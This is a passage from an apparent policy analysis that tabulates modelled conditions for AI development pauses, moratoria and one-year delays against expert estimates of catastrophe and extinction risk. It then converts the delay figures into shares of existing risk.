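| Common rule for three laboratories (Gan) | Catastrophe probability at full speed | About 4% | 1% by 2030 (expert panel, rapid progress) to 75% (AI Futures Project) |
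| Moratorium between two states (Roussel and colleagues) | How bad defeat is, compared with catastrophe | 39% as bad | From tolerable to worse than extinction |
| Verified US–China pause (Gan) | Unit cost of monitoring | 47 at the start, against an assumed 27 | No estimates in these units |
| Plan A | Chance that states keep the deal | 31% if the baseline risk is 60%, 73% if it is 10% | About 50%, from the project itself |
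| AI that brings wealth but not longer lives (Jones) | Extinction risk | 4.9% | Survey medians of 0.38% to 10% |
| One-year delay, economic cost (Sytsma) | Fall in extinction risk | 0.6 points | Not surveyed |
| One-year delay, people now alive (Bostrom) | Fall in extinction risk, from 20% | 1.9 points, or 0.5 at the actual death rate | Not surveyed |
| One-year delay, humanity's survival (Binder) | Fall in extinction risk, from 20% | 0.08 points | Not surveyed |
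| Agreement that could lead to tyranny | How bad tyranny is, compared with extinction | 1.6 times as bad | From better than extinction to worse |

The three rows on a one-year delay are easier to compare as shares of the existing risk. At a 20 percent risk, Binder's condition requires safety research to remove only 0.4 percent of the remaining risk each year, which even someone with little faith in alignment research could accept. Bostrom's basic model requires 9.5 percent, which is within the range that modellers assume but more than a pessimist would expect.

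The economic condition depends much more on the starting risk. Lowering the risk by 0.6 percentage points means removing 1 percent of it if it starts at 60 percent, 6 percent if it starts at 10 percent, and 20 percent if it starts at the tournament experts' 3 percent. At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the costs of a year's delay would exceed its benefits even if it removed the whole risk.
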